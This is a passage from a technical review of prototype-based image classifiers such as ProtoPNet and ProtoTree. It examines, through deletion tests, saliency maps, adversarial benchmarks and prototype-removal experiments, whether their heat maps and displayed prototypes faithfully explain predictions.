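Their method of counting routes through the layers gives a rough estimate for VGG19. With equal weights, and with pooling treated as averaging, the influence on a latent patch follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 31 pixels in each direction. About 90 per cent of the influence comes from a square 126 pixels wide, which covers less than a third of the photograph. Only about 15 per cent comes from the 32-pixel square under the peak. If this is roughly right, a peak on the bird's head means that the head matters more than the tail, but a tight box around the bill leaves out most of what produced the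 score.

Trained weights are not equal, and two networks with the same receptive field can differ greatly in how they use it, so the size of the error has to be measured. Researchers can test how much the pixels inside a receptive field contribute by changing them and recomputing the score. Carmichael and colleagues run an experiment of this type themselves, so their claim that nobody can verify each pixel's contribution is too strong.

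There is already evidence that distant pixels have a large influence in vision transformers. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) had five part-based and prototype-based transformers process each highlighted region without the rest of the image, and accuracy on CUB fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar input, since retraining the last layers recovered part of it. Transformers also mix information across the whole image in every layer, so these figures don't apply to the convolutional networks behind most of the disputed heat maps.

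Carmichael et al. and Wolf et al. reject the location claim but accept most of the score claim. Carmichael et al. describe the explanations of prototype networks as part of the actual prediction process, and Wolf et al. call the decision faithful with respect to the distances. Both groups can accept that a prototype and its match look alike, but if the boxes are in the wrong place, viewers are comparing the wrong parts of the photographs.

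### A correct location without a reason

Even if measurements showed that a box encloses exactly the pixels that determine a score, the viewer would not know whether the match came from the red of the crown, the shape of the bill or the grain of the photograph. Shapley values have the same limitation, because they also show only where the relevant pixels are.

The arithmetic of the comparison does not show which visual features produced the match. The squared distance is a sum of at least 128 squared differences, one for each number in the two vectors. A programmer can print every term and see which numbers agree, but the numbers have no names such as "red crown".

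Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, turn this problem into a condition. For ProtoPNet's reasoning to be interpretable, they argue, two image patches must be similar for the network if and only if they look similar to a person. They derive the condition in four steps:

1. An interpretable system describes its decisions in terms that are simple and meaningful to the user. The description must also be credible, which means that it matches the model's internal reasoning.
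2. ProtoPNet's description consists of pairs of patches, one from the new image and one from a training image. This resembles the way people explain such decisions to each other.
3. Pointing to a pair of patches explains something to another person only if that person finds them similar for the same reasons.
4. If the network has other reasons, the user would have to understand the latent patches themselves. These are the output of a deep convolutional network, which is what the prototypes were supposed to make understandable.

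Hoffmann and colleagues then test each direction of the condition, one with adversarial perturbations and the other with image compression, and report that neither always holds.

They accept the score claim and, at least for the sake of discussion, the location claim, and they repeat Chen and colleagues' reason for upsampling. But they reject the resemblance claim. Correctly placed heat maps are neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to meet their condition.

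### Whether the condition asks too much

The derivation has a gap, because its third step requires the same reasons while the condition it arrives at requires only the same verdicts. A network that matched red crowns by colour and a birdwatcher who matched them by shape could agree on every photograph in CUB and disagree only on unusual images, such as a crown of the right shape in the wrong colour. The condition therefore guarantees shared reasons only if it covers altered and invented images as well as ordinary ones, which makes it much harder to satisfy.

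The explanation is also vague about what counts as similar. The network outputs a similarity score, but Hoffmann and colleagues set no general threshold above which two patches are similar. They do describe a score of 4 or more as very high in their experiments. People also judge similarity differently, and an ornithologist may see a likeness between two wing bars that a beginner misses.

The two directions of the condition also matter to different degrees. If a high score can occur without a visible likeness, the display is directly affected, because a viewer who looks at the pair will either be puzzled or make up a reason. If a visible likeness can occur with a low score, the explanation of the current prediction may still be correct, because it shows the prototypes that did score highly, but the viewer will be less able to predict how the network will treat another photograph. The resemblance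 claim needs only the first direction, that a high score comes with a likeness a person can see.

The most serious doubt is whether an explanation that fails the condition is unfaithful. A network might match two X-ray patches because of a faint texture that no radiologist can see. If the texture does indicate disease, a display that gives the pair, the correct location and the correct score accurately reports what the network computed, even though the radiologist can't understand the match. Hoffmann and colleagues' definition of interpretability combines faithfulness, which they call credibility, with understandability to the user, and a network can have one without the other. Strictly applied, their condition would also rule out a network that found real signs of disease that people overlook.

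This defence works only if the display is meant to show only a distance between vectors. Chen and colleagues also promise a similar concept, and the display puts two pictures side by side so that the viewer can see the likeness. A radiologist will probably credit the match to something visible, such as the outline of a shadow. If the network used the invisible texture, the radiologist's explanation is false, even though every number on the screen is correct.

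Hoffmann and colleagues consider this danger greater with medical images than with bird images, because people are good at noticing when two bird parts don't match and much worse at judging medical images. They present their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototype networks are useful in general.

Testing the resemblance claim requires a person to look at the image regions that produced a score. If the boxes are misplaced, that person may be judging pixels that had little to do with the match, whether or not they see a likeness. Researchers therefore need to measure first how much the highlighted pixels contribute to the score.

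## Do the highlighted pixels produce the similarity score?

If a heat map is accurate, changing the highlighted pixels should lower the similarity score sharply, and changing the rest of the photograph should hardly affect it. Some researchers test this by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how much of the score remains. Others alter everything outside the box around the highlighted pixels and check whether the score changes.

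### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues ran a deletion test on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. For each pair of a photograph and a prototype, it has five steps:

1. Find the grid cell with the highest similarity to the prototype and note its value, s.
2. Rank the photograph's pixels by their importance in the map under test.
3. Black out the top a per cent of the pixels and run the network on the altered photograph.
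4. Read the similarity at the same cell again and divide it by s. The result, τ(a), is the share of the score that remains.
5. Repeat this for values of a up to 2 per cent, in steps of 0.1, and take the area under the curve of τ(a).

Two per cent of a 224 by 224 photograph is about 1,000 pixels, the size of one grid cell. If the deletions had no effect, τ would stay at 1 and the area under the curve would be 0.02. Xu-Darme and colleagues multiply this area by 10,000, so a result of 200 means no effect. Half of any result is the average percentage of the similarity score that remains, so 176 means that the cell kept 88 per cent of its score.

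The location claim is about which pixels produced the winning cell's value, so reading that same cell each time tests the claim directly. The network's own score may fall less than τ suggests, because the network would take the new maximum over the whole grid.

The test compares the network's own upsampled heat map with the maps from two saliency methods, which trace the winning cell's similarity score back through the backbone to the pixels.

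### Two maps that use the backbone

SmoothGrad times input starts from the gradient, which is the rate at which the similarity changes when a pixel changes slightly. Gradients vary erratically between neighbouring pixels, so SmoothGrad averages them over several copies of the photograph with random noise added (ten in this test). The method then multiplies this average by the pixel's value to estimate the pixel's contribution to the similarity. If the similarity were a plain weighted sum of pixel values, each pixel's gradient would be its weight, and the product would be exactly how much the similarity would fall if that pixel were set to zero. A deep network does not compute a plain weighted sum, so the product only estimates that change.

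The other method is Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) designed for ProtoPNet in *This looks more like that*. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that treats a network's output as an amount to share out among the units of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels. PRP shares out a similarity score in three stages:

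1. The whole score goes to the winning cell, and the other 48 cells get nothing.
2. PRP divides the cell's amount among the numbers in its latent patch. Each number gets a share proportional to 1/(d + ε), where d is the squared difference between patch and prototype for that number and ε is a small constant. The numbers that agree most closely therefore get the most. With a score of 7 and three numbers whose squared differences are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the shares would be 4, 2 and 1 (leaving ε aside).
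3. The amounts then pass down through the backbone. Each unit divides its amount among the units that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. A unit that holds 4 and received contributions of 3, 1 and −2 passes on 3, 1 and 0. For the last step, from the first layer to the pixels, PRP uses a variant of this rule that takes account of the lowest and highest possible pixel values.

Relevance propagation is designed to preserve the total, so the pixels' amounts should add up to roughly the similarity score. But many other ways of dividing the score would also add up, and PRP's rules are design choices. For example, Gautam and colleagues chose to ignore negative contributions. The second stage can also give an oddly large share to a number that is close to zero in both vectors, because the vectors agree almost perfectly there. This may happen when neither picture contains some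 feature.

PRP is itself a post hoc method, so researchers have to test its maps just as they test the upsampled ones.

### Results of the deletion test

The table gives the average percentage of the similarity score that remained on test photographs, with the original result in brackets. The last column comes from a shorter paper on the same experiments, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), which adds a map of random values as a baseline.

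| Network and backbone | Photographs | Upsampling | SmoothGrad times input | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | Cropped birds | 74 (148) | 68 (136) | 69.5 (139) | 94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | Cropped birds | 71 (142) | 66 (132) | 60.5 (121) | 93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | Cars | 88 (176) | 70.5 (141) | 68 (136) | 94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | Uncropped birds | 95 (190) | 82 (164) | 65 (130) | 98 |
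| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | Cars | 90.5 (181) | 84 (168) | 71 (142) | 97 |

In every row, deleting the pixels that upsampling ranks highest lowers the similarity score less than deleting those that either saliency method ranks highest. For ProtoPNet on cars, deleting upsampling's pixels lowers the score by 12 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for PRP's pixels and 6 per cent for random ones. The heat map does better than chance in this case, but it misses most of the pixels that matter to the score.

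The results for cropped birds are much kinder to ProtoPNet. With ResNet50, upsampling's pixels cost 29 per cent of the score and PRP's 39.5 per cent, so the heat map's pixels have nearly three quarters of the effect of PRP's. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that this is because the bird fills more of a cropped photograph, so that even a random guess is less likely to miss it. But random pixels cost only 7 per cent on cropped birds, about as little as on cars, so the heat maps must be pointing somewhere useful. (A fairer baseline would be a compact spot in a random place, because a heat map's top pixels form a spot and the random ones are scattered.)

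ProtoTree's heat maps are hardly better than chance at identifying the pixels that produce the similarity score. On uncropped images of birds, deleting the pixels they rank highest leaves 95 per cent of the score, compared with 98 per cent when random pixels are deleted. Deleting the pixels that PRP ranks highest leaves 65 per cent, so there are influential pixels that ProtoTree's heat maps miss.

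ProtoPNet may fall short partly because its heat map enlarges all 49 similarities, while both saliency methods start from only the cell with the highest similarity. This can't explain ProtoTree's shortfall, because its heat maps also show only that cell. The half-cell offset that Araujo and colleagues' figures imply for ResNet-50 may hurt such a small spot more than a broad patch.

On cars, individual results typically lie about 20 percentage points from the average for upsampling and about 24 for PRP, so a particular heat map may be much better or worse than the average. The car results also come from a ProtoPNet with an accuracy of only 71.4 per cent, while Sacha and colleagues reached 88.1 per cent with theirs. A better-trained network might give different maps.

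### Why the prototypes' own photographs exaggerate the effect

Xu-Darme and colleagues also ran the test on the training photographs from which the prototypes came. The losses there look much larger. ProtoPNet on cars keeps 45.5 per cent of its similarity score when the deleted pixels are chosen by upsampling and 30.5 per cent when they are chosen by PRP, but it keeps only 60 per cent when they are chosen at random.

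The similarity formula probably explains much of this. On these photographs the score starts at its maximum, log(1/ε), which is 9.21 when ε is 0.0001, the value Gautam and colleagues give. The logarithm is so steep there that a squared distance of 0.001 cuts the score by 26 per cent, to 6.81. ProtoTree converts distance into similarity with e^(−d²), so the same change would lower its score only from 1 to 0.999. Consistent with this, random deletions on its prototypes' photographs lower the score by only about 1 per cent.

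This also complicates another result from Xu-Darme and colleagues. To find out how many pixels account for most of the score, they continued deleting pixels by PRP, up to 10 per cent of the photograph. For ProtoPNet with ResNet50, the score fell below a fifth of its original value before 2 per cent of the pixels were gone. The same drop took about 7 per cent, or 3,500 pixels, for ProtoPNet with VGG19 and for ProtoTree. They interpret these areas as the size of the effective receptive field.

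The comparison between the two ProtoPNets is reasonable. Surprisingly, VGG19's effective receptive field seems to be larger than ResNet50's, even though its full receptive field is much narrower. The comparison with ProtoTree is less meaningful, because the score falls by four fifths at a squared distance of about 0.19 in ProtoPNet and 1.61 in ProtoTree.

### Biases that a heat map invents or hides

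A misplaced heat map can make a network look biased when it isn't. CUB includes an outline of every bird, so Xu-Darme and colleagues could check how often the maps highlighted the background. They took the top 2 per cent of pixels in each map and counted a patch as background if fewer than 5 per cent of those pixels lay on the bird.

| Network and backbone | Upsampling | SmoothGrad times input | PRP |
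|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 (cropped) | 23.3% | 19.9% | 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 (cropped) | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 (uncropped) | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% |

ProtoTree's own heat maps, made by upsampling, place more than half of the test patches on background. In one example, the model appears to compare the branches of two trees, but PRP's map of the same match also covers the bird. Under PRP, only 0.5 per cent of the patches lie on background. The gap is similar for the prototypes themselves, with 35.4 per cent on background under upsampling and only one prototype under PRP. Someone who trusted the upsampled maps might discard a sound model or wrongly remove a third of its prototypes.

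The 0.5 per cent is probably too favourable to the network, though. A patch passes the check if 50 of its 1,000 pixels touch the bird, even if the other 950 are sky. PRP's pixels can also be scattered over the photograph, and a random scatter would pass almost every time if the bird filled, say, a tenth of the picture. So the check alone can't establish that PRP is right. The deletion test is a better reason to prefer PRP's maps, because they highlighted pixels that matter to ProtoTree and the heat maps did not. The 51.9 per cent is therefore probably mostly an artefact of upsampling, but that doesn't mean ProtoTree ignores the background.

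Some reliance on background also seems to be real. With VGG19, all three maps put at least a sixth of ProtoPNet's patches there.

Heat maps can also hide a bias. Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on PASCAL VOC 2007, where 15 to 20 per cent of the horse photographs carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the heat map covered the lower left corner of the source photograph, which contained both grass and the watermark. PRP assigned most of the relevance to the watermark, but a viewer of the heat map could easily have assumed that the network had learned that horses stand on grass.

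They also planted a bias by pasting a yellow square, like a sticky note, onto half of the stop signs in a set of American traffic photographs. On a test photograph with the square, the heat maps of the ten stop-sign prototypes highlighted broad areas next to the square. The PRP maps showed relevance on the square itself for every prototype, though more for some than others.

### Adding pixels to a random image

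Gautam and colleagues checked their maps with a relevance ordering test, which runs the deletion test in reverse. It starts from a random image and replaces its pixels with those of a real photograph, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the similarity score should rise early. They ran the test on 50 stop-sign photographs and averaged the results over all ten prototypes of the class, then repeated it with the yellow square added to the same photographs.

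In both cases, the similarity score rose faster with PRP's order than with the heat map's, and so did the score for the class "stop sign". This test builds up a photograph, while Xu-Darme and colleagues' test damages one. Because the two tests distort the image in quite different ways, it is reassuring that their results agree on which map is better.

The test also showed that two of the ten prototypes already had high similarity scores with the random starting image, before it contained any pixels from a photograph. No map could give a sensible location for such a match. Gautam and colleagues conclude that these two prototypes had learned nothing specific.

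### Is deletion a fair test?

A photograph with black patches is unlike anything in the training set, so its score may fall because the image is strange and not because it has lost the evidence. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) rejects deletion tests for explanations that attribute a prediction to concepts such as stripes. It argues that nobody knows the right way to delete a concept, and that setting it to a constant may push the model's internal values outside the range of real data. Both objections also apply to pixels. Xu-Darme and colleagues stopped at 2 per cent in their main test to limit the problem.

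Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the method of deletion matters. Their model was a vision transformer, not a prototype network, and it classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ranked parts of 116 test scans with several saliency methods, deleted them in steps of 5 per cent and recorded the model's confidence. They did this with four kinds of deletion: replacement with an extreme black value, replacement with an extreme white value, replacement with the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the transformer's calculations. The table gives the area under the confidence curve for three of the saliency methods and for a random order. Lower values are better.

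| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, every method scored close to random, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. Under attention masking, the same HiResCAM maps scored clearly better than random. The black patches probably disrupted the model's output wherever they were, so the order in which they were added made little difference. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM were the best two methods under all four kinds of deletion, but which of them ranked first varied.

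This failure doesn't seem to affect Xu-Darme and colleagues' results. If black pixels had lowered ProtoPNet's score wherever they fell, the random map would have reduced it as much as PRP did, but it did so by only 6 or 7 per cent on test photographs. Xu-Darme and colleagues also made far smaller deletions than Poolpol and colleagues, who used a black value outside the normal range of the scans. Even so, the MRI study is a reason to distrust small differences between methods. A different way of deleting pixels might eliminate the 1.5-point gap between PRP and SmoothGrad with VGG19, though probably not the gap of 20 percentage points between upsampling and PRP on cars.

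Like the Shapley values in Wolf and colleagues' test, SmoothGrad times input has a built-in advantage here because it estimates the effect of setting pixels to zero. PRP doesn't use that estimate, but it did better than SmoothGrad in four of the five rows.

Which output the researcher records also matters. *GRAPE* (2026) introduces a prototype-based classifier for medical images and runs a deletion test on 200 chest X-rays with active tuberculosis. The test replaces the highlighted pixels with an average value and tracks the probability of the predicted class instead of a similarity score. This probability stayed high throughout for both GRAPE and the comparison model, with an area under the curve above 0.92 out of 1. The paper attributes this partly to GRAPE spreading its evidence over 100 prototypes per concept and partly to the backbone's use of texture from the whole image.

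A simpler reason may be that probabilities hardly change when a class has a big lead. In the woodpecker example, the red-bellied woodpecker's 15.85-point lead could shrink by 8 points and its probability against its rival would still be above 99.9 per cent. A deletion test on the class probability can therefore miss a large fall in the similarity score, which a heat map is supposed to explain.

### Changing everything outside the box

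Sacha and colleagues instead test the pixels outside the box. If the box contains all the pixels that produced the score, altering pixels outside it should not affect the score. They define the misalignment of a heat map as the largest change in the similarity map that any alteration outside the highlighted area can cause. They cannot try every alteration, so they search for one with a large effect using an adversarial perturbation, an image change computed to alter a chosen quantity inside the model.

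For each test photograph in CUB, they take the prototype with the highest score and draw a box around the top 10 per cent of its heat map. Then they calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the score, and shift every pixel outside the box by up to 0.01 in the direction that lowers it. They repeat this 40 times, with a limit of 0.4 on the total change to any pixel. The visibility of the result depends on the scale of the pixel values. A change of 0.4 is large if black is 0 and white is 1.

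They compare the original and the altered photograph with four measures:

- **Location change** is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes divided by the area they cover together. It is 0 if the box stays put and 100 per cent if the two boxes don't touch.
- **Activation change** is the percentage by which the prototype's similarity score falls.
- **Rank change** is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that now score higher than this one.
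- **Accuracy change** is the fall in the network's accuracy, in percentage points.

The paper's supplement gives results, averaged over three training runs, for four networks in their original form, each with a ResNet34 backbone.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% | 8.2 |
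| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% | 4.8 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% | 12.1 |

None of the networks' similarity scores depend only on the highlighted pixels. In ProtoPNet, changing pixels outside the displayed box can lower the score by almost a quarter. ProtoPNet does even worse on Stanford Cars, with an activation change of 28.4 per cent and a location change of 35.3 per cent.

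Of the four measures, activation change is the most direct evidence about location, because it would be zero if the box contained every pixel that affects the score. Movement of the box is weaker evidence, because a change in a losing cell can stretch or shift the box while the winning cell and the score stay the same. An average location change of 24 per cent is also ambiguous. It could mean that most boxes slid sideways by about a seventh of their width, or that a quarter of them moved to a different part of the photograph.

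Accuracy change is the weakest evidence. The box surrounds the match for only one prototype, so the attack can alter the rest of the bird. If the box is on the head, the attack can distort the wing, which should change the scores of prototypes that match wings. A network with perfect heat maps could therefore lose accuracy in this test. A prototype's rank could change too, because it depends on the scores of other prototypes, which change when their own regions are altered. Rank changes are also hard to compare between networks, since ProtoPNet starts with about ten times as many prototypes as ProtoTree or ProtoPool.

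TesNet's low activation change may partly reflect how it measures similarity. Sacha and colleagues retrained it without the loss terms that set its prototypes apart, and it remained just as robust. They suggest that its inner product explains this robustness. ProtoPNet uses a logarithm instead, so doubling a small squared distance always lowers the score by about 0.69, however close the match still is. A fall in the score therefore doesn't measure the same thing in both networks.

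The results also depend on the backbone. With VGG16 in place of ResNet34, ProtoPNet's activation change drops from 23.7 to 7.0 per cent and its location change from 24.0 to 17.9 per cent. Sacha and colleagues think the likely cause is VGG16's narrower receptive field, as one would expect from Carmichael and colleagues' objection. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the deletion results, in which VGG19 seemed to draw on a larger area than ResNet50. However, the two studies used different versions of VGG and ResNet, and nobody has run both tests on the same networks.

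### Possible and ordinary dependence

An attack finds the worst change it can, which may be very different from anything that happens in ordinary photographs. The box encloses at least 5,000 pixels, which leaves up to 45,000 outside. Suppose each pixel outside has the same tiny effect on the score. Random noise at some pixels raises the score and at others lowers it, so most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about √45,000, or 212, times the effect of one pixel. The attack changes every pixel in the harmful direction, so its total is 45,000 times that effect, more than 200 times the total from noise. Pixels that barely affect the score individually can therefore change it a lot together.

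The benchmark thus refutes the strict form of the location claim, that only the pixels in the box affect the score. It doesn't show that the surroundings contributed much to the score of the original photograph. One could read ProtoPNet's result as mildly encouraging, since the score kept three quarters of its value while the attack could change most of the image. But the search may have missed the most harmful change, so the largest possible drop could be greater. Running the same attack inside the box would show how much more sensitive the score is to the highlighted pixels than to the others.

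In 2025, Schlinge and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary ones by replacing the attack with mild random noise. They drew the box around the top 5 per cent of the PRP map instead of the upsampled one, added noise outside it, and measured the changes for the five highest-scoring prototypes in each CUB photograph. PRP's boxes were most reliable for PIP-Net, second most reliable for ProtoPNet, and less reliable for ProtoPool. The position of the best match was less stable in ProtoPNet than in PIP-Net, and Schlinge and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet's prototypes respond to broader regions than PRP shows.

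This is a useful check on PRP, which does well in the deletion tests. A map can do well in those tests by finding some pixels that matter a lot, even if it leaves out others. PRP can therefore be much better than upsampling at picking out influential pixels and still miss part of what produced a score. Schlinge and colleagues' networks were 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the original ones on birds and cars, so their results may not carry over fully to better-trained versions.

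Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, applied Sacha and colleagues' benchmark to newer networks, including some built on vision transformers. Their own network, ProtoQuant, compares image patches with a fixed set of learned vectors and leaves the backbone unchanged. In its transformer version, the attack lowered the prototype's score by 0.07 per cent, while the location change was 20.3 per cent. For ProtoViT, the transformer network of Ma and colleagues, the figures were 2.9 and 21.7 per cent. Janusz and colleagues attribute the shifting boxes to inaccuracies in current methods for drawing prototype matches. A box that moves this much while the score barely changes does not reliably show which pixels produce the score.

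A third transformer network in the comparison, InfoDisent, had the opposite problem. Its box hardly moved (0.37 per cent) and its top prototype's score hardly fell (0.11 per cent), but its accuracy dropped from 83.7 to 67.2 per cent. Many predictions changed because the class totals also depend on other prototypes, whose scores the attack had altered.

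## Do the displayed prototypes account for the decision?

The tests so far trace a similarity score back to pixels. The score claim is about the next step, from the similarity scores to the predicted class. The weighted sum of all the similarity scores gives the class score exactly, but the few prototypes displayed may not explain the decision by themselves.

### Contributing, necessary and sufficient

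In the woodpecker example, taking away the red-bellied woodpecker's three printed prototypes one after another gives these totals and leads over the red-cockaded woodpecker:

| Prototypes removed | Red-bellied total | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.736 | 15.850 |
| Head | 25.067 | 8.181 |
| Head and wing | 20.117 | 3.231 |
| Head, wing and the third in the display | 15.807 | −1.079 |

A prototype contributes to a decision if removing it changes the totals, and it is necessary if removing it changes the predicted class. The head prototype contributes 7.669 points, but it isn't necessary, because the predicted class stays the same without it. Removing any two of the three prototypes doesn't change the predicted class either, but removing all three does.

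This calculation holds the rival's total fixed and compares only two of the 200 species. Some third species could overtake the red-bellied woodpecker sooner.

A set of scores is sufficient if it guarantees the predicted class whatever the remaining scores are. The three printed prototypes add up to 16.929 points, which would beat the red-cockaded woodpecker's 16.886 even if the other seven red-bellied prototypes had scored nothing. But someone who sees only those three matches doesn't know the red-cockaded total. They know at most that no other prototype scored above 3.890, the lowest of the three scores. If all ten red-cockaded prototypes had scored that much, their species would have about 41.6 points (using the average of its printed weights) and would win easily. The three prototypes contribute to the decision and are together necessary to beat this rival, but they are not sufficient.

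Even a display meant to show only the largest contributions has to rank prototypes by weight times similarity. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that two prototype networks for text rank prototypes by similarity alone, so a close match with a small weight can displace the prototype that contributed most. These networks also illustrate each prototype with the nearest training text, which plays no part in the calculation. ProtoPNet avoids this problem through projection. Ranking by similarity alone makes no difference in the woodpecker example, where the printed weights are nearly equal, but it could matter in a network with more uneven weights.

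### Removing the prototypes that seem to detect a yellow square

If a network has learned to use something it shouldn't, an obvious remedy is to find the responsible prototypes and delete them. Gautam and colleagues tested this with their photographs of American traffic signs, which they sorted into five classes: restriction, speed limit, stop, warning and yield. They pasted their yellow square onto every stop sign in the training set, instead of half of them, and trained a ProtoPNet. The network then recognised every stop sign in the test set that had the square, but only 6.5 per cent of those without it. Random guessing among the five classes would do better, so the network was clearly relying on the square.

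None of the heat maps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly marked the square, though two seemed to touch it. Gautam and colleagues then removed each prototype alone and each pair together, and measured the accuracy on signs with the square. Accuracy fell only when they removed one or both of those two, and removing both caused the largest drop, to 21.6 per cent. At this point the heat maps and the removals agreed on which prototypes were responsible.

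Next they retrained the final layer, leaving the backbone and the remaining prototypes unchanged. Accuracy on signs with the square rose again to 88.8 per cent. The table also gives results for two variants of the experiment.

| Training set | Test signs | Original network | Suspect prototypes removed | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on every stop sign | With square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
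| | Without square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Square on half of the stop signs | With square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Without square | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Square on 15% of stop signs, labelled as speed limits | With square | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| | Without square | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

The final layer receives only similarity scores, so no choice of weights could have restored this accuracy if only the two deleted prototypes had responded to the square. The scores of the remaining prototypes must therefore have contained enough information about the square to identify most of the signs. If the retrained layer had instead learned to use the sign itself, accuracy on signs without the square should also have risen, but it stayed at 38.2 per cent.

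Removing a prototype can fail to reveal what it responds to. The woodpecker's head prototype contributed the most points, but removing it did not change the prediction because the lead was large. Similarly, each of the other eight stop-sign prototypes could have responded to the square without being necessary. The removals correctly identified which prototypes the network's current weights depended on, but not where else the same information was available.

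The figure for signs without the square rose from 6.5 to 38.2 per cent even though the network had lost two of its stop-sign prototypes. Similarity scores are always positive, so removing a prototype can help a stop sign only if that prototype gave more points to another class than to stop signs. At least one of the two must have done this, so a prototype's official class is not a reliable guide to how it contributes to the sum.

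When only half of the stop signs in training had the square, removing the two suspect prototypes made almost no difference. Gautam and colleagues take this as further evidence that the heat maps were misleading. This result is weaker evidence than that from the first experiment, though, because this network also recognised 94.6 per cent of signs without the square, so it could have stopped using the square altogether and still classified nearly all the signs correctly. The PRP maps give a better reason to think that the information was spread out, because they showed relevance on the square for all ten prototypes.

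The variant with false labels avoids this ambiguity. It imitates a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with training data so that a chosen mark triggers a wrong answer. The network recognised 96 per cent of ordinary stop signs but only 1 per cent of those with the square, most of which it classified as speed limits. The heat maps suggested that a single speed-limit prototype was responsible, but deleting it did not stop the attack. Accuracy on the marked signs rose to only 6.5 per cent, and retraining the final layer lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

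Gautam and colleagues conclude that deleting prototypes is not a workable way to remove such a bias, and propose removing the affected training images and retraining instead. To find these images, they cluster the PRP maps of all ten prototypes. Their best clustering methods sorted more than 99 per cent of the images correctly in both variants.

Retraining can even bring back deleted prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues removed prototypes from a network, retrained its final layer and summed the absolute weights on the removed prototypes. The more prototypes they tried to remove, the larger this sum became. Their editing method, ProtoRSet, kept the prototypes out while maintaining or slightly improving accuracy. The unwanted information may still have remained, since other prototypes may respond to the same thing.

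*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) deals with this more directly by retraining the prototypes. A user marks an unwanted feature, and an extra loss term penalises all the prototypes of the class for responding to it. However, the method crops its example of the feature from the photograph, using a box that contains 95 per cent of a prototype's activation. If the heat map is misplaced, the box may contain grass when the prototype was responding to a watermark, and the network would learn to ignore the grass instead.

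### Images that share an explanation

Whether the displayed scores are sufficient can be calculated without deleting anything. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* does this for its toy penguin network. Here are the network's weights and the scores of two images with the same best match:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image 1 | Score in image 2 |
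|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Emperor total** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Royal total** | | | **115** | **115** |

The network classifies image 1 as a royal penguin and image 2 as an emperor, although a display of the best match would be the same for both. Chen and colleagues' score sheets also list the class totals, which can't all be the same for two images with different predictions. But a reader can learn only the outcome from the totals, not the reason for it.

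The paper borrows its solution from formal logic, where an abductive explanation is a set of conditions that guarantees a conclusion. For a prototype network, the conditions are statements about similarities, and every image that meets them must get the same class. The simplest way to find such a set has four steps:

1. Add the highest similarity score that is not yet on the list.
2. Assume that every unlisted prototype could have any score between zero and the lowest score on the list.
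3. For each rival class, work out the worst case. Unlisted prototypes with a higher weight for the rival get the maximum, and those with a higher weight for the predicted class get zero.
4. Stop if the predicted class still wins against every rival. Otherwise, return to step 1.

For image 1, the list starts with the royal beak at 8. In the worst case, the royal crests score 0 and the three other prototypes score 8, which gives the emperor 216 points and the royal penguin 120, so the beak score alone is not sufficient. The next entry is the emperor neck patch at 3, so no unlisted prototype can score more than 3. In the worst case, the emperor now gets 81 points and the royal penguin 95, so these two scores are a sufficient set.

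The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, so it would be strange to present it as a reason for the answer. It belongs in the set because its score of 3 is the second highest, which means that all the remaining matches were poor. A sufficient set therefore includes limits on the competing evidence as well as evidence for the prediction, so it reads less naturally than a list of matching parts.

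The paper also describes a method that uses the distances between prototypes, which are fixed after training. Suppose a latent patch is at distance 1 from a head prototype, and the head prototype is at distance 5 from a wing prototype. By the triangle inequality, the patch is at a distance between 4 and 6 from the wing prototype, so its similarity to that prototype is at most log(17/16), or about 0.06. Each listed pair of patch and prototype can rule out high scores for many other pairs. Once the list is sufficient, the program drops every pair that the guarantee doesn't need.

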